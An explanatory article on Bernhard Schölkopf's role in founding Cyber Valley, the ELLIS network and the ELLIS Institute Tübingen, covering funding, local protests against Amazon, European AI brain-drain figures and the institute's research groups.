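# Bernhard Schölkopf, Cyber Valley, ELLIS and the case for European AI

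## Schölkopf and the founding of Cyber Valley, 2016

Bernhard Schölkopf, born in Stuttgart in 1968, is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) in Tübingen, a university town in the south-west German state of Baden-Württemberg. He researches machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Schölkopf helped found three organisations that try to attract machine learning researchers to Europe and keep them there. The first was Cyber Valley, a regional consortium founded in 2016 that included large companies from the start. The others are the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of researchers founded in 2018, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which he has directed since July 2023.

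### The director and the institute

Schölkopf became known for his work on kernel methods and support vector machines and later worked on causal inference. *Prof. Bernhard Schölkopf*, a short biography from Cyber Valley, puts these fields first among his work. A support vector machine separates two classes of data by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Often no straight boundary can separate the classes. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, which gives the inner product of two data points (roughly, how similar they are) after a mapping φ into a space with many more dimensions, where a straight boundary may exist. The learning method needs only these products, so the computer never has to carry out the mapping. Researchers in causal inference try to work out causes from correlations. A statistical model can learn from a table of towns that higher towns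 are colder, but it takes a causal model to work out that cooling a town would not raise its altitude.

Schölkopf worked in both industry and public research early in his career. The Max Planck Society's *Prof. Bernhard Schölkopf* lists AT&T Bell Laboratories, Microsoft Research and the biotech start-up Biowulf Technologies. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Schölkopf, 2025) omits Bell Labs and lists the German National Research Center for Computer Science in Berlin from 1997, Microsoft Research in Cambridge from 1999 and Biowulf in New York from 2000. He became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in 2001 and moved to the new MPI-IS in 2011. He won the Leibniz Prize, among the highest German research honours, in 2018, and shared the Allen Newell Award with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2022.

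The Max Planck Society is an organisation for basic research with institutes across Germany. It builds its institutes around directors, who each choose the research programme of a department, hire its staff and have a long-term budget that does not depend on the next grant application. The federal government and the states pay for the society jointly, so a state ministry that wants a strong research site has to deal with the directors there, especially over buildings. Baden-Württemberg's science ministry put 41 million euros into the MPI-IS building in Tübingen and 23 million into one in Stuttgart, according to its answer to a parliamentary question, printed in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beziehungen zwischen dem Cyber Valley und dem Landkreis Böblingen* (2025).

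### The launch in Stuttgart

On 15 December 2016 the state's minister-president, Winfried Kretschmann, its science minister, Theresia Bauer, and the president of the Max Planck Society, Martin Stratmann, launched Cyber Valley in Stuttgart's Neues Schloss. The partners signed a letter of intent that day, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Start des Cyber Valley Baden-Württemberg* (2016).

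Credit for Cyber Valley went to institutions. The state government's press release, *Cyber Valley* (Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg, 2016), said the partners had come together "on the initiative of the Max Planck Society". The Max Planck Society's *Go-ahead for Cyber Valley* (2016) shared the credit between the society and MPI-IS. The University of Stuttgart issued much the same text as the state government but dropped the phrase about the Max Planck Society, possibly just out of local pride. *Verkübelt und verkabelt* (2023), by the cultural researchers Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, supports the society's account. It traces the idea of a large AI site in Tübingen and Stuttgart to the society around 2008. That idea first led to the founding of MPI-IS in 2011, and the plan for a wider consortium then developed at the institute.

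The state pledged more than 50 million euros over the coming years. The plan had four parts:

- Nine research groups to begin with, on money from the state, the companies and a group of regional foundations.
- Ten professorships at the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen. Each university would provide two "bridge" professorships shared with MPI-IS, the state would pay for two more at each, and the companies would endow one chair in each city.
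- A joint doctoral school, the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems, from summer 2017. The project as a whole was to train up to 100 doctoral students.
- A shared building, in a second phase and with special funding.

The partners also wanted start-ups, and a short path from basic research to products.

None of the three press releases mentions Schölkopf, whose public part begins the following year. On 26 October 2017, Bauer and the regional press came to Tübingen for a presentation of the project, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) quoted Schölkopf alongside the minister and the head of Bosch's AI centre. He described an ecosystem that would start from a strong scientific position in machine learning, draw talent from abroad and found new companies. Stronger claims about his role came later, from organisations with ties to him. The Villa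 Aurora & Thomas Mann House's *Bernhard Schölkopf* (2022), a profile of one of its own honorary fellows, called him "instrumental in founding and shaping" Cyber Valley. In Cyber Valley's anniversary piece, *2016* (2026), he appears among the participants at the launch and says that "we started Cyber Valley" out of a conviction that AI could change the world. But in the same piece Matthias Tröndle, who heads the scientific coordination office at MPI-IS, says "we founded", and Michael Black, Schölkopf's fellow director, speaks of what "we" believed in 2016. It is fair to call Schölkopf a co-founder, but this evidence is not enough to call Cyber Valley his creation.

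### Facebook out, Amazon in

The list of companies changed within a year of the launch, though later accounts obscure this. All three releases from December 2016 name Facebook. Current partner lists omit it and count Amazon and the Berlin automotive engineering firm IAV among the founders.

| Company | Launch, December 2016 | Max Planck list, October 2017 | "Partner since", by the ministry's list | "Founding" partner in 2026 |
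|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | yes | yes | 6 December 2018 | yes |
| BMW | yes | yes | 16 August 2018 | yes |
| Daimler (now Mercedes-Benz) | yes | yes | 5 July 2018 | yes |
| Porsche | yes | yes | 26 July 2018 | yes |
| ZF Friedrichshafen | yes | yes | 14 December 2018 | yes |
| Facebook | yes | no | not listed | no |
| IAV | no | yes | 13 November 2018 | yes |
| Amazon | no | about to join | 1 December 2018 | yes |

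Facebook was no longer on the Max Planck Society's list of backers by October 2017, when the society published *Amazon wants to join Cyber Valley*. Reuters' *Amazon backs German artificial intelligence research hub* (2017) still counted Facebook among the backers on 23 October, though the agency may have been using the older list. It is still unclear why Facebook left or whether it ever contributed any money.

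The "founding partner" label is easier to explain. The dates that the ministry gave the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg all fall between July and December 2018, even for companies that were represented at the Neues Schloss in 2016. Formal agreements probably replaced the letter of intent in the second half of 2018, and the companies that signed them became the founders. By then Amazon had joined and Facebook had left. This would justify the wording in the Max Planck Society's *Cyber Valley*, which calls Amazon a founding partner without saying when it joined. But it would not justify the anniversary piece's claim that Amazon was in the consortium "at its founding" in 2016, since Cyber Valley's own chronicle of its first five years has Amazon joining in October 2017.

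Amazon promised 1.25 million euros for research groups, the same as each of the other companies. It also promised a research centre with 100 jobs next door to MPI-IS, and 420,000 euros a year for doctoral students and postdocs at the institute. Schölkopf welcomed this as help in training people for both science and industry.

Schölkopf also held a post at Amazon. In 2017 the Max Planck Society announced that he and Black would support the new centre as "distinguished Amazon scholars"; Amazon had just bought Body Labs, a company Black co-founded. Schölkopf's CV gives the job a more senior title, "Amazon Distinguished Scientist / VP (part-time)", and dates it from 2017 to 2023. He was therefore a part-time vice president of Amazon while also a director of the institute that was to receive its research money. The society disclosed the link from the beginning, though not the rank, and such double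 posts are common in machine learning. But the arrangement was already months old when the ELLIS open letter of April 2018 expressed a wish for research independent of industry, and it continued throughout the dispute that followed in Tübingen.

### The protests in Tübingen

The first rally against Cyber Valley took place on 6 July 2018, under the motto "Against the sell-out of the city, the university and the knowledge", according to the activists' account in the Berliner Gazette, *NoCyberValley*. The activists formed a loose group called the Alliance against Cyber Valley. In their call to the rally, which the left-wing daily Junge Welt reprinted in *Dokumentiert* (2018), they objected that the Max Planck Society, the state, industry and the universities had settled the project without any public discussion, and that it tied politics, science and industry closely together. They also worried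 about Tübingen's already high rents, the possible use of AI research in weapons and surveillance, and the involvement of Amazon, which they saw as a business that makes its money from other people's data.

On the evening of 29 November 2018, students occupied a lecture hall in the Kupferbau, a university building. They wanted a say in the university's decisions, better basic funding, openness about externally funded research, and a strong "civil clause", a rule that binds a university to peaceful research. The European Students' Union backed them a week later in *BM75* (2018), which described the occupation as a protest against underfunding and against prestige projects of the state government and the university's leadership. After the occupation, the protesters held another rally in February 2019 and joined the Easter peace march in Stuttgart. According to the DFG-VK (2021), a German peace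 organisation, they asked for the civil clause to cover the whole technology park, and then increasingly opposed Amazon's building plans.

Those plans needed the city's consent, because Amazon held an option on a municipal plot. The council's agenda for December 2018, published by the Universitätsstadt Tübingen (2018), included an extension of the option. Before the final decision, the university's rector, Bernd Engler, publicly urged the city to strengthen the research site. He argued in the University of Tübingen's *Entscheidung für den Forschungsstandort notwendig* (2019) that Tübingen was still well behind the world's top locations and that nobody could foresee the consequences of a refusal.

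The council voted on 14 November 2019. Activists protested so loudly that they had to leave the chamber. The councillors were torn between distrust of Amazon and the prospect of jobs, Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik write, but they approved the sale. The buyer was a developer that would put up the building and lease it to Amazon. The protest lost its most tangible aim with the vote, and the pandemic then brought it to an end. The centre opened in February 2023. The two researchers judged that the active protesters were few, but that they had many sympathisers and changed how the consortium worked.

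The closest Schölkopf came to a public reply was in a company press release two weeks after the vote. Amazon (2019) announced a "Lablet" in Tübingen, a basic research unit whose staff would choose their own questions and share papers, code and data. Schölkopf, its scientific adviser, promised steady exchange with politicians and civil society and said: "We are convinced that AI should serve the public." The statement addresses the complaint about secrecy, but not those about rents, weapons research and the place of companies in public science, and it came from someone with a post at Amazon.

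The consortium responded in August 2019 by setting up an ethics committee, the Public Advisory Board, whose members the science minister appointed. The board reviews the ethical and social implications of projects that apply to Cyber Valley's research fund, which the industry partners finance. It makes recommendations, and its spokesperson, the ethicist Regina Ammicht Quinn, says it never saw itself as a moral control body. Cyber Valley today presents the board as an outcome of the occupation. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik add that a group on the city council had also pushed for it, and that the board was not meant to see the companies' own research. That was a large gap for protesters whose main slogan was "Amazon not in Tübingen!" The state spent 170,000 euros on the board between 2019 and 2024.

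Philipp Hennig, a machine learning professor who found the building occupied when he arrived to give a lecture, concedes in hindsight in Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026) that townspeople could not have understood what was happening on the AI campus: "We had never made an effort to tell them." Ammicht Quinn remembers the occupiers as polite, with general fears but no concrete demands. Her recollection conflicts with the list of demands they published on 1 December 2018, although she is probably right that the university alone could not have met most of them.

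### What the money built

State support grew far beyond the 50 million euros pledged in 2016. Cyber Valley's *World's first ELLIS Institute opens* (2024) put it at more than 370 million by June 2024, and the ministry's answer of May 2025 gives about 433 million for measures begun by the end of 2024. The 433 million is not fully comparable with the 2016 pledge, because roughly 300 million went to constructing or buying buildings, for which the 2016 plan had foreseen separate funding. The remaining 133 million or so for people and programmes is more than twice the pledge. It includes 30 million for the Tübingen AI Center, a joint centre of the university and MPI-IS, and 25 million for the ELLIS Institute. Some of the programmes run until 2033, so part of the money has been committed but not yet spent. These figures exclude the Hector Foundation's 100 million euros for the ELLIS Institute.

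The research side of the plan went well. Ten research groups had started by 2018, one more than first planned. By early 2022 the doctoral school had 217 students, more than double the original ceiling, and had received over 2,000 applications since its launch. By then Cyber Valley counted nearly 100 research groups and professorships, though many of these would have been in Stuttgart or Tübingen anyway. The ministry reported state money for four additional professorships, as the 2016 plan had foreseen, but declined to say how many professors belong to Cyber Valley, because it counts anyone at the partner institutions who works on AI or robotics.

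Work on the first Cyber Valley building in Tübingen did not begin until January 2022, and researchers were due to move in from the end of 2024. Two ministers handed over the building, which has 6,400 square metres of space, on 14 November 2025, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reported. Südwest Presse's *Cyber Valley Start-up Campus* (2026) puts the expected number of jobs on a neighbouring site at over 1,000, up from an earlier 700.

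The start-up network had seven members at the end of 2019, 30 two years later, 67 in June 2024 and 94 in April 2025. These figures count companies that joined the network and don't show how many exist because of it. The state government called the balance of costs and benefits positive throughout, but it was judging its own spending, and its answer contains no figures on the start-ups' sales, staff or survival.

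Cyber Valley has marked its tenth year mostly with recollections, while the press has been cooler. The Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Cyber Valley feiert Jubiläum* describes the record as mixed, and its headline calls the research first-rate and products scarce. The Südwest Presse's *Zehn Jahre Cyber Valley in Tübingen* (2026) reports that Tübingen's mayor, Boris Palmer, appealed to industry when the new minister-president, Cem Özdemir, visited in September 2026. Black writes in the anniversary piece that the start-ups "were always the goal", so the shortage of products matters by the founders' own standard.

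## The 2018 open letter and the founding of ELLIS

On 24 April 2018, sixteen months after the launch of Cyber Valley, a group of machine learning researchers asked European governments in an open letter to create ELLIS, a laboratory with sites in several countries and posts attractive enough to keep the best researchers from leaving Europe. The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) compared the plan to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded after the Second World War, partly to stop their physicists from moving to the United States. In December the researchers founded a society under the ELLIS name. It grew into a network of research groups across Europe, but governments never built the proposed laboratory.

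### The argument

The signatories wrote that machine learning was at the heart of a revolution in AI on which much of Europe's future competitiveness would depend. They said that Europe was not keeping up, that most of the top labs were in North America, and that both North America and China were investing far more. European Commission estimates for 2016, reported by the research-policy news service Science|Business, support the claim about investment. They show AI investment of at most 3.2 billion euros in Europe, compared with almost 10 billion in Asia and 18 billion in the United States.

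Basic research was meanwhile moving into companies, which paid more and gave their scientists a lot of freedom. Armbruster (2018), in *Ein Spitzen-Verbund für maschinelles Lernen*, reported that firms such as Google and Facebook let their AI specialists publish papers and present them at the main academic conferences, and that Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called this a deliberate way of recruiting. Universities everywhere were struggling to keep their best people, who also taught the next generation. Europe also faced the problem that the leading companies in the field were under American or Chinese control.

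A few European centres were still first-rate, but US companies were constantly trying to recruit almost all their top researchers. The signatories did not think that research money alone would help. "There is no shortage of funding for AI research," they wrote. The hard part was attracting outstanding researchers, who determine how good a lab is and attract others. They cited Max Planck directorships and full professorships at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, as examples of the few European jobs that could attract such people. They argued that Europe's best centres should join forces and create more such jobs.

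The line about funding seems to conflict with the letter's complaint about investment and its request for long-term money. The line makes sense if Europe lacked permanent money without grant conditions, like the budget of a Max Planck director. The whole design depends on the signatories' claim that a few people determine whether a lab succeeds. This is plausible, but they gave no figures to support it.

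The version of the open letter that ELLIS (2018) keeps online differs from the one governments received. TechHQ's *Scientists call for establishment of European AI lab* quoted the original wording in 2018, and a slide presentation by ELLIS (2021) reproduces the letter's opening.

| Passage | Original, April 2018 | Text online now |
|---|---|---|
| Top labs in North America | "most of the top labs" | "many of the top labs" |
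| Leading companies under US or Chinese control | "all of the companies" | "most of the companies" |
| Europe's strong sites | Cambridge, Zurich, Tübingen and Paris | no cities, only Max Planck and the French bodies CNRS and INRIA |
| US labs in Europe | six companies, with their cities | "Large US players" |

A note on the web page marks a passage about a rival proposal as a later addition, but these changes are unmarked. They are small and make the letter easier to defend. The list of cities was probably removed because ELLIS by then wanted support from places that were not on it.

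### An EMBL for machine learning

The signatories modelled ELLIS on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental organisation that 21 European countries funded at the time. ELLIS would likewise have labs at the strongest academic sites in its partner countries, and each lab would eventually be as large as a major Max Planck institute. It would offer permanent jobs to outstanding people early in their careers, with a path to the equivalent of a full professorship. In answers later added to the web page, the organisers promised a tenure decision within four years. Researchers from other countries would choose each country's fellows, so that the same standard applied everywhere.

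Doctoral students would take their degree at an ordinary university and spend at least a year at an ELLIS site other than their main one. ELLIS would take a modest share in a company its researchers founded and claim nothing more, provided they set it up in a partner country. Founders could take generous leave, use the lab's infrastructure for a while and get legal and administrative help.

Researchers could also split their time between ELLIS and a company. The signatories wanted basic research "independent of industry interests", but noted in a footnote that joint appointments with industry would help a good deal to make job offers competitive. As a safeguard, researchers would be free to publish any joint work that used public money. The signatories wanted all this to start in 2018 because they considered the existing funding structures too slow.

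### The signatories and Schölkopf's part

The first signatories worked in Germany, France, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. TechHQ counted 20 of them, while Science|Business reported almost 200 signatories in December. The higher number probably includes people who signed later, since the organisers invited readers to add their names. Stratmann, the Max Planck Society's president, backed the appeal at once. Cyber Valley's *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems* also printed praise from two Canadians: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Rich Zemel of the Vector Institute in Toronto, which the signatories had cited as a model.

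It is unclear who drafted the letter. The University of Tübingen's press release, *Spitzenforscher fordern europäisches Institut für maschinelles Lernen* (2018), names no lead author and does not mention Schölkopf. It gives his Tübingen colleague Matthias Bethge as the scientific contact. The signatories wanted to build on a joint doctoral programme between Cambridge and Tübingen, and on the cooperation of MPI-IS and Cyber Valley with the Paris AI institute PRAIRIE. Given these links to Tübingen, somebody there probably contributed heavily to the draft, but not necessarily Schölkopf.

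His work promoting the plan is better documented. He explained ELLIS to the press in December 2018, spoke for it at a meeting with Baden-Württemberg's minister-president in April 2019, and again when the network inaugurated its research groups in 2020. Times Higher Education's *Interview with Bernhard Schölkopf* (2019) rightly calls him "a founder" of ELLIS rather than the sole founder.

### Where the researchers go

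The signatories conflated the loss of researchers from universities to companies with the loss from Europe to the United States. The evidence for the move into companies is strong. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites a study of publication records in which a quarter of the AI researchers at five leading institutions went into industry. Companies also do most of the work that attracts researchers. They produced 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, according to the AI Index figure in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

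Whether Europe is still losing people to the United States depends on whom one counts. The letter was about a small elite, and the nearest figures come from *Is America's loss really Europe's gain?* (Candelon, Cavin and Zuluaga Martínez, 2025), which puts about 60 per cent of the world's top 2,000 AI researchers in the United States and traces one-fifth of those, roughly 240 people, to continental Europe. In *How much research talent could Europe grab from the US?* (2025), the think tank Bruegel reports that up to a fifth of researchers at top US universities once studied in Europe.

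The signatories were right that losing 240 of the best people is serious, but Candelon and colleagues calculate that even a historic return of Europeans would close only half the gap between the American and EU shares of the elite. Chinese and Indian nationals make up 85 per cent of the foreigners in technical jobs at leading American AI labs. Less than 1 per cent of the AI specialists at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic took their first degree in the EU. On these numbers, Europe would have to recruit in Asia as well as keep its own graduates. All three authors have worked for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and some of the companies they discuss are past or present clients of their employers.

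Among senior professionals more broadly, Europe was still losing more people than it gained at the start of 2026, even though it has about 30 per cent more AI talent per head than the United States (Kiorri, 2026, *The AI brain drain*). Kiorri attributes the loss mainly to pay and computing power. Comparable AI jobs typically pay 30 to 70 per cent more in the United States than in most of Europe, before share options, and researchers who want to work on the largest models move to where the computing power is.

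Three months later, Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) provided the most striking evidence against a continuing brain drain. The Berlin think tank's study used public career profiles of about 1.6 million AI workers and reported that, for the first time in years, more of them were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. However, Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* traces the reversal to figures on tech workers in general, not only AI specialists, and describes Europe's lead as very small. Moves had fallen in both directions, but those to the United States had fallen more steeply.

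Interface's figures for individual countries need caution too. By Interface's count, the number of AI researchers and engineers rose by 65 per cent in Germany within a year and fell by 45 per cent in France, but labour markets rarely change that fast. Interface sorted the profiles with a language model that classified 80 of 100 test cases correctly, and its data leave out people without a public profile. Its finding that Germany now trains more of its own AI workforce (49.8 per cent, up from 46) is more believable. But such a share can also rise because fewer foreigners arrive, which Interface suspects happened in France.

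BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) shows a similar trend for researchers in all fields. International moves by people with doctorates fell by 19 per cent, and English-speaking countries lost ground to continental Europe. The drain that the signatories described has therefore slowed for the workforce as a whole and may have stopped, though the United States is still far ahead at the very top. American politics and layoffs in the tech industry probably did more to slow the drain than anything European researchers built.

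### American labs in Europe

The signatories conceded that US companies also benefited European research. They wrote that the companies had opened labs in Europe largely to compete for local talent, but that these labs made the surrounding areas more attractive to students and researchers and trained people who sometimes went on to found companies.

Speaking for himself, Schölkopf told Science|Business more bluntly in December 2018 that it was "a good thing" if American companies started labs in Europe: "We can't hide good students from them." The companies would recruit through ELLIS, but they would recruit anyway, and he preferred students to do their industry internships in Europe. He would have liked DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought, to stay independent, but he was glad it had at least stayed in Europe. He was hardly neutral, since he then held his part-time post at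 Amazon and, as Armbruster noted, had just spent several months at its Seattle headquarters.

This is a good argument about keeping people. A researcher at an American lab in Zurich or Tübingen can supervise local students, write papers with university colleagues and leave to start a company nearby, which someone who has moved to California mostly cannot do. But the concession undercuts the complaint about foreign control. The parent company decides what happens to the results and how long the lab stays open, so more American labs would leave Europe just as dependent on American owners.

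Good research has not reliably produced strong companies either. Candelon and colleagues name Canada and Britain as centres of AI research that often struggled to turn breakthroughs into commercial success. The signatories had taken inspiration from Canada, and their second aim, after doing the best basic research, was to create economic impact and jobs in Europe.

### The rival proposal

Eight weeks after the ELLIS letter, 600 AI experts signed a competing one. Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) had started the initiative behind it, then called CLAIRE and now CAIRNE. The initiative called for investment in every area of AI and across all of Europe. It also proposed a large central hub, modeled on CERN, to supply computing power and data that no single lab could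 afford.

Some of its supporters thought machine learning was too narrow a basis. In DFKI's *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*, the Leuven computer scientist Luc De Raedt called it an illusion that deep learning would solve all of AI, because intelligent machines must also reason, as a self-driving car must about traffic rules. DFKI's director, Wolfgang Wahlster, added that the goal was not to beat the United States and China in "narrowly defined publication statistics". He was probably referring to ELLIS, which measured its quality by publications at the leading conferences.

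The ELLIS signatories kept their focus on methods based on learning because they believed these methods were driving the current revolution in AI and offered the best chance of approaching human-level general intelligence. Later developments support their choice, as the language models that now dominate AI are deep neural networks that reason as well as learn. Later developments also support CAIRNE's case for shared computing. By April 2019, ELLIS itself was describing computing capacity as a limit on the impact of European groups.

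The two sides agreed to endorse each other's proposals, treat them as complementary and coordinate their efforts. They had common ground from the start, since CLAIRE's vision document cited the ELLIS letter as a sign of how urgent the matter was. But the agreement did not settle where the money should go. In February 2020 the European Commission proposed a "lighthouse centre" for AI, and Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020) reported that the two groups disagreed about it. Hoos wanted a hub that would host up to 800 visiting researchers and employ only support staff. Nuria Oliver, an ELLIS board member, wanted a network with several labs, like EMBL. ELLIS's scientific coordinator, Daniela Diaconu, doubted that a single organisation could meet so many different needs.

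### From laboratory to network

The researchers founded the ELLIS society in Montreal during NeurIPS, the field's leading conference. The announcement by ELLIS (2018) gives the date as 6 December, while the 2021 slides give 4 December. The founders included Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Zoubin Ghahramani, Sepp Hochreiter, Cordelia Schmid, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Max Welling and Schölkopf. Schölkopf said that ELLIS wanted top research to continue "in the open societies of Europe". Audi, Bosch, Siemens, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Nvidia promised support. The society had no public funding yet. It planned to begin with a few company-sponsored doctoral posts and fellowships, and to create the intergovernmental structure later.

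Four months later, in April 2019, the plan had changed. After some 20 researchers met in Stuttgart that month, ELLIS's *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action* (2019) described a laboratory on the EMBL model as a long-term goal that would need firm, coordinated commitments from national governments. It proposed two smaller steps in the meantime. "ELLIS units" would be groups at existing universities and institutes, with at least 1.5 million euros a year each, and larger "ELLIS institutes" would follow where a country was willing to pay. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Baden Württemberg’s Minister President Kretschmann receives Europe's leading AI researchers* (2019), Schölkopf still held up EMBL as the example to follow and warned that without ideal conditions for research, young talent would move "to greener pastures in places like the United States".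 Baden-Württemberg contributed 1 million euros to a fellowship programme.

ELLIS had 17 units by the end of 2019 and inaugurated 30 on 15 September 2020, in 14 countries including Israel. Schölkopf and Bethge led the Tübingen unit. According to Cyber Valley's *ELLIS inaugurates 30 research units at leading institutions across Europe* (2020), the units committed about 300 million euros over five years, a fifth of it for exchanges, workshops and other joint activities. That averages 2 million euros a year per unit, which is above the minimum but a fifteenth of what ELLIS had in mind for a full institute. The network has grown since, though its exact size in 2026 is unclear.

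The fellowship programmes bring together researchers from different countries who work on the same subject. ELLIS began in 2019 with 11 programmes and more than 100 researchers. By April 2021 it had 13 programmes, on subjects from robot learning to climate science. One covers symbolic machine learning, which is close to the combination of learning and reasoning that De Raedt had asked for.

The doctoral programme is the part of ELLIS closest to what the letter proposed. Its first central recruiting round, in 2020, drew 1,339 applicants, and by the following April the programme had 75 doctoral students and postdocs at 53 institutions. It supplements existing graduate schools. Each student has two supervisors from the network and spends at least six months at an academic institution abroad or in a European industrial lab. The organisers had once planned a full year away. Schölkopf later told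 Droesser, in *Don’t chase after the Americans*, that supervision in two countries was a bonus students would not get in the same way in America.

The proposed intergovernmental body does not exist. No treaty binds governments to fund ELLIS, and its units depend on their host institutions and any grants they win. Without that body, much of the rest of the design could not be carried out. ELLIS is a society whose members work for universities and research institutes, so it cannot offer a Europe-wide career from first post to professorship, and it has no inventions of its own to which the generous start-up rules could apply. Researchers in the network gained colleagues, students and some travel money, but a unit could not by itself match an offer from Google. The separate ELLIS institutes, the first of which opened in Tübingen, were left to compete for people at that level.

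## The ELLIS Institute Tübingen

The first ELLIS Institute started work in Tübingen in July 2023, with 100 million euros from a private foundation and 25 million from the state of Baden-Württemberg. Unlike an ELLIS unit, it has its own staff and budget, which makes it Germany's closest equivalent to the labs proposed in the open letter. By 2026 it had 13 research groups, and none of their leaders is known to have left for a company. But its yearly budget is less than half what the signatories had in mind, and most of it comes from a gift that runs for ten years.

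### The donor

On 17 December 2020, the foundation of SAP co-founder Hans-Werner Hector promised up to 100 million euros over ten years for fellowships in Tübingen, which were to form the core of a future institute. The pledge was announced at an online event with the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, according to ELLIS (2020). Schölkopf called the fellowships a milestone on the way to a Europe that could compete with the world's AI hotspots.

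The funding agreement followed on 27 January 2022, with a ceremony in Stuttgart's Neues Schloss, where Cyber Valley had begun five years earlier. The foundation's pledge was no longer qualified by "up to". The German press-release service idw (2022) reported that the foundation would give a total of 100 million euros over the next ten years, and that the state would add 25 million and provide premises and administration.

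Schölkopf, who was to be founding director, has described his part in winning the gift only briefly. In the announcement by ELLIS (2022), he said he was grateful for the chance to "talk extensively" with Hector about a "paradigm shift", the move to systems that cope with a complex world by learning from observations. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen reported that at its opening he spoke of their friendship and thanked Hector for his trust. They were connected before the pledge, as Schölkopf has been a Hector Fellow since 2018, according to the Hector Fellow Academy's *Prof. Dr. Bernhard Schölkopf*.

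Schölkopf did not say who approached whom. He probably did most to persuade Hector to pay for machine learning, but Hector was already funding researchers in Tübingen independently of him. The university has had a Hector Institute for education research since 2014.

The institute formally began on 1 July 2023, after its advisory board approved the start. Schölkopf became scientific director while still president of ELLIS. Baden-Württemberg's science minister, Petra Olschowski, promised that the institute would be able to compete with the research departments of major AI companies, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Top European location for artificial intelligence*. She opened the institute in June 2024, at the end of a week of workshops whose speakers included LeCun.

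### What a fellow gets

The institute is a non-profit limited company (gGmbH), legally separate from the university and the Max Planck Society. It hires principal investigators, who each lead a research group, as "Hector Endowed Fellows". Their positions initially last six years and come with money for staff and equipment, full academic freedom, no teaching and very little committee work. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows* also promises "globally competitive" packages and links them to the institute's private funding.

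The signatories of the open letter had wanted permanent jobs, but the institute's own contract is temporary. Private money funds the attractive early years, and permanent jobs have to come from the institute's publicly funded partners. A fellow can hold a second appointment at MPI-IS, which has a tenure track, and outstanding senior candidates can become professors at the university. Almost all the principal investigators have a second affiliation at MPI-IS or the Tübingen AI Center.

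Schölkopf is the institute's scientific director, a director at MPI-IS and co-director of the AI Center. The institute's website lists his Max Planck department among its research groups. This overlap makes cooperation easy but also makes it hard to tell what the institute has added. Its researchers are presenting 48 papers at NeurIPS 2026, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *News*, but some of that work would probably have been done in Tübingen without the institute.

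### Thirteen groups

In 2023 the Tübingen AI Center reported that the institute planned to recruit up to 15 principal investigators (*First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows*). In 2026 the institute listed 13 groups, not counting Schölkopf's department. The table shows ten of the group leaders and where they worked before.

| Group leader | Joined | Came from | Subject |
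|---|---|---|---|
| Celestine Mendler-Dünner | September 2023 | MPI-IS | machine learning in society |
| Wieland Brendel | September 2023 | MPI-IS | robust machine vision |
| Antonio Orvieto | September 2023 | ETH Zurich (doctorate) | training of deep networks |
| Jonas Geiping | October 2023 | University of Maryland | safety and efficiency |
| Frank Hutter | May 2024 | University of Freiburg, where he keeps a post | automated machine learning |
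| Maksym Andriushchenko | September 2025 | EPFL, Lausanne | AI safety and alignment |
| Maximilian Dax | September 2025 | ETH Zurich and the institute itself | AI for science |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | October 2025 | Microsoft Research, Cambridge | secure AI agents |
| Jakob Macke | 2026 | University of Tübingen | AI for neuroscience and physics |
| Kashyap Chitta | 2026 | Nvidia | robot learning |

The other three are Rediet Abebe, T. Konstantin Rusch and Shiwei Liu.

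Six of the ten people in the table had already studied or worked in Tübingen. Dax wrote his doctorate under Schölkopf, and Chitta earned his at the university before he went to Nvidia. In the institute's announcement that Macke had joined, its managing director, Tobias Leismann, called retaining him in Tübingen a significant achievement.

Keeping people was half the purpose of the open letter, so these appointments count as successes. The institute has so far made less progress on Kretschmann's 2022 promise that it would attract "the stars of the scene" from all over the world. Geiping is the only one of the ten who came straight from an American university. Most of the ten arrived as postdocs or junior group leaders, though the signatories did want to hire outstanding people early in their careers. Abdelnabi and Chitta both came from company labs, the reverse of the move the signatories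 feared.

Mendler-Dünner is the first founding member to leave. In Cyber Valley's *2022* (2026), she said that the institute had been a strong reason for her to continue her career in Europe, and that she would take up a professorship at ETH Zurich in the autumn of 2026. Her departure leaves the institute with 12 groups, but it is hardly a defeat, because the signatories had named an ETH professorship as one of the few European jobs that could keep top researchers.

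Two others have co-founded companies and still lead their groups. Andriushchenko helped start Exponential Security Labs in June 2026, and Brendel helped start Ontic Labs, which won 3 million euros from the German innovation agency SPRIND in July. It is too early to call retention a success, though, because the first six-year contracts run until the autumn of 2029.

### Research on AI safety

The 2022 announcement stressed that many AI systems cannot recognise cause and effect, and that researchers in Tübingen were working to solve this problem. Causality is Schölkopf's field, but the groups that have joined since work on a much wider range of topics. Dax, for example, helped develop a machine learning method for analysing gravitational waves, and Macke builds models of how networks of neurons process sensory information.

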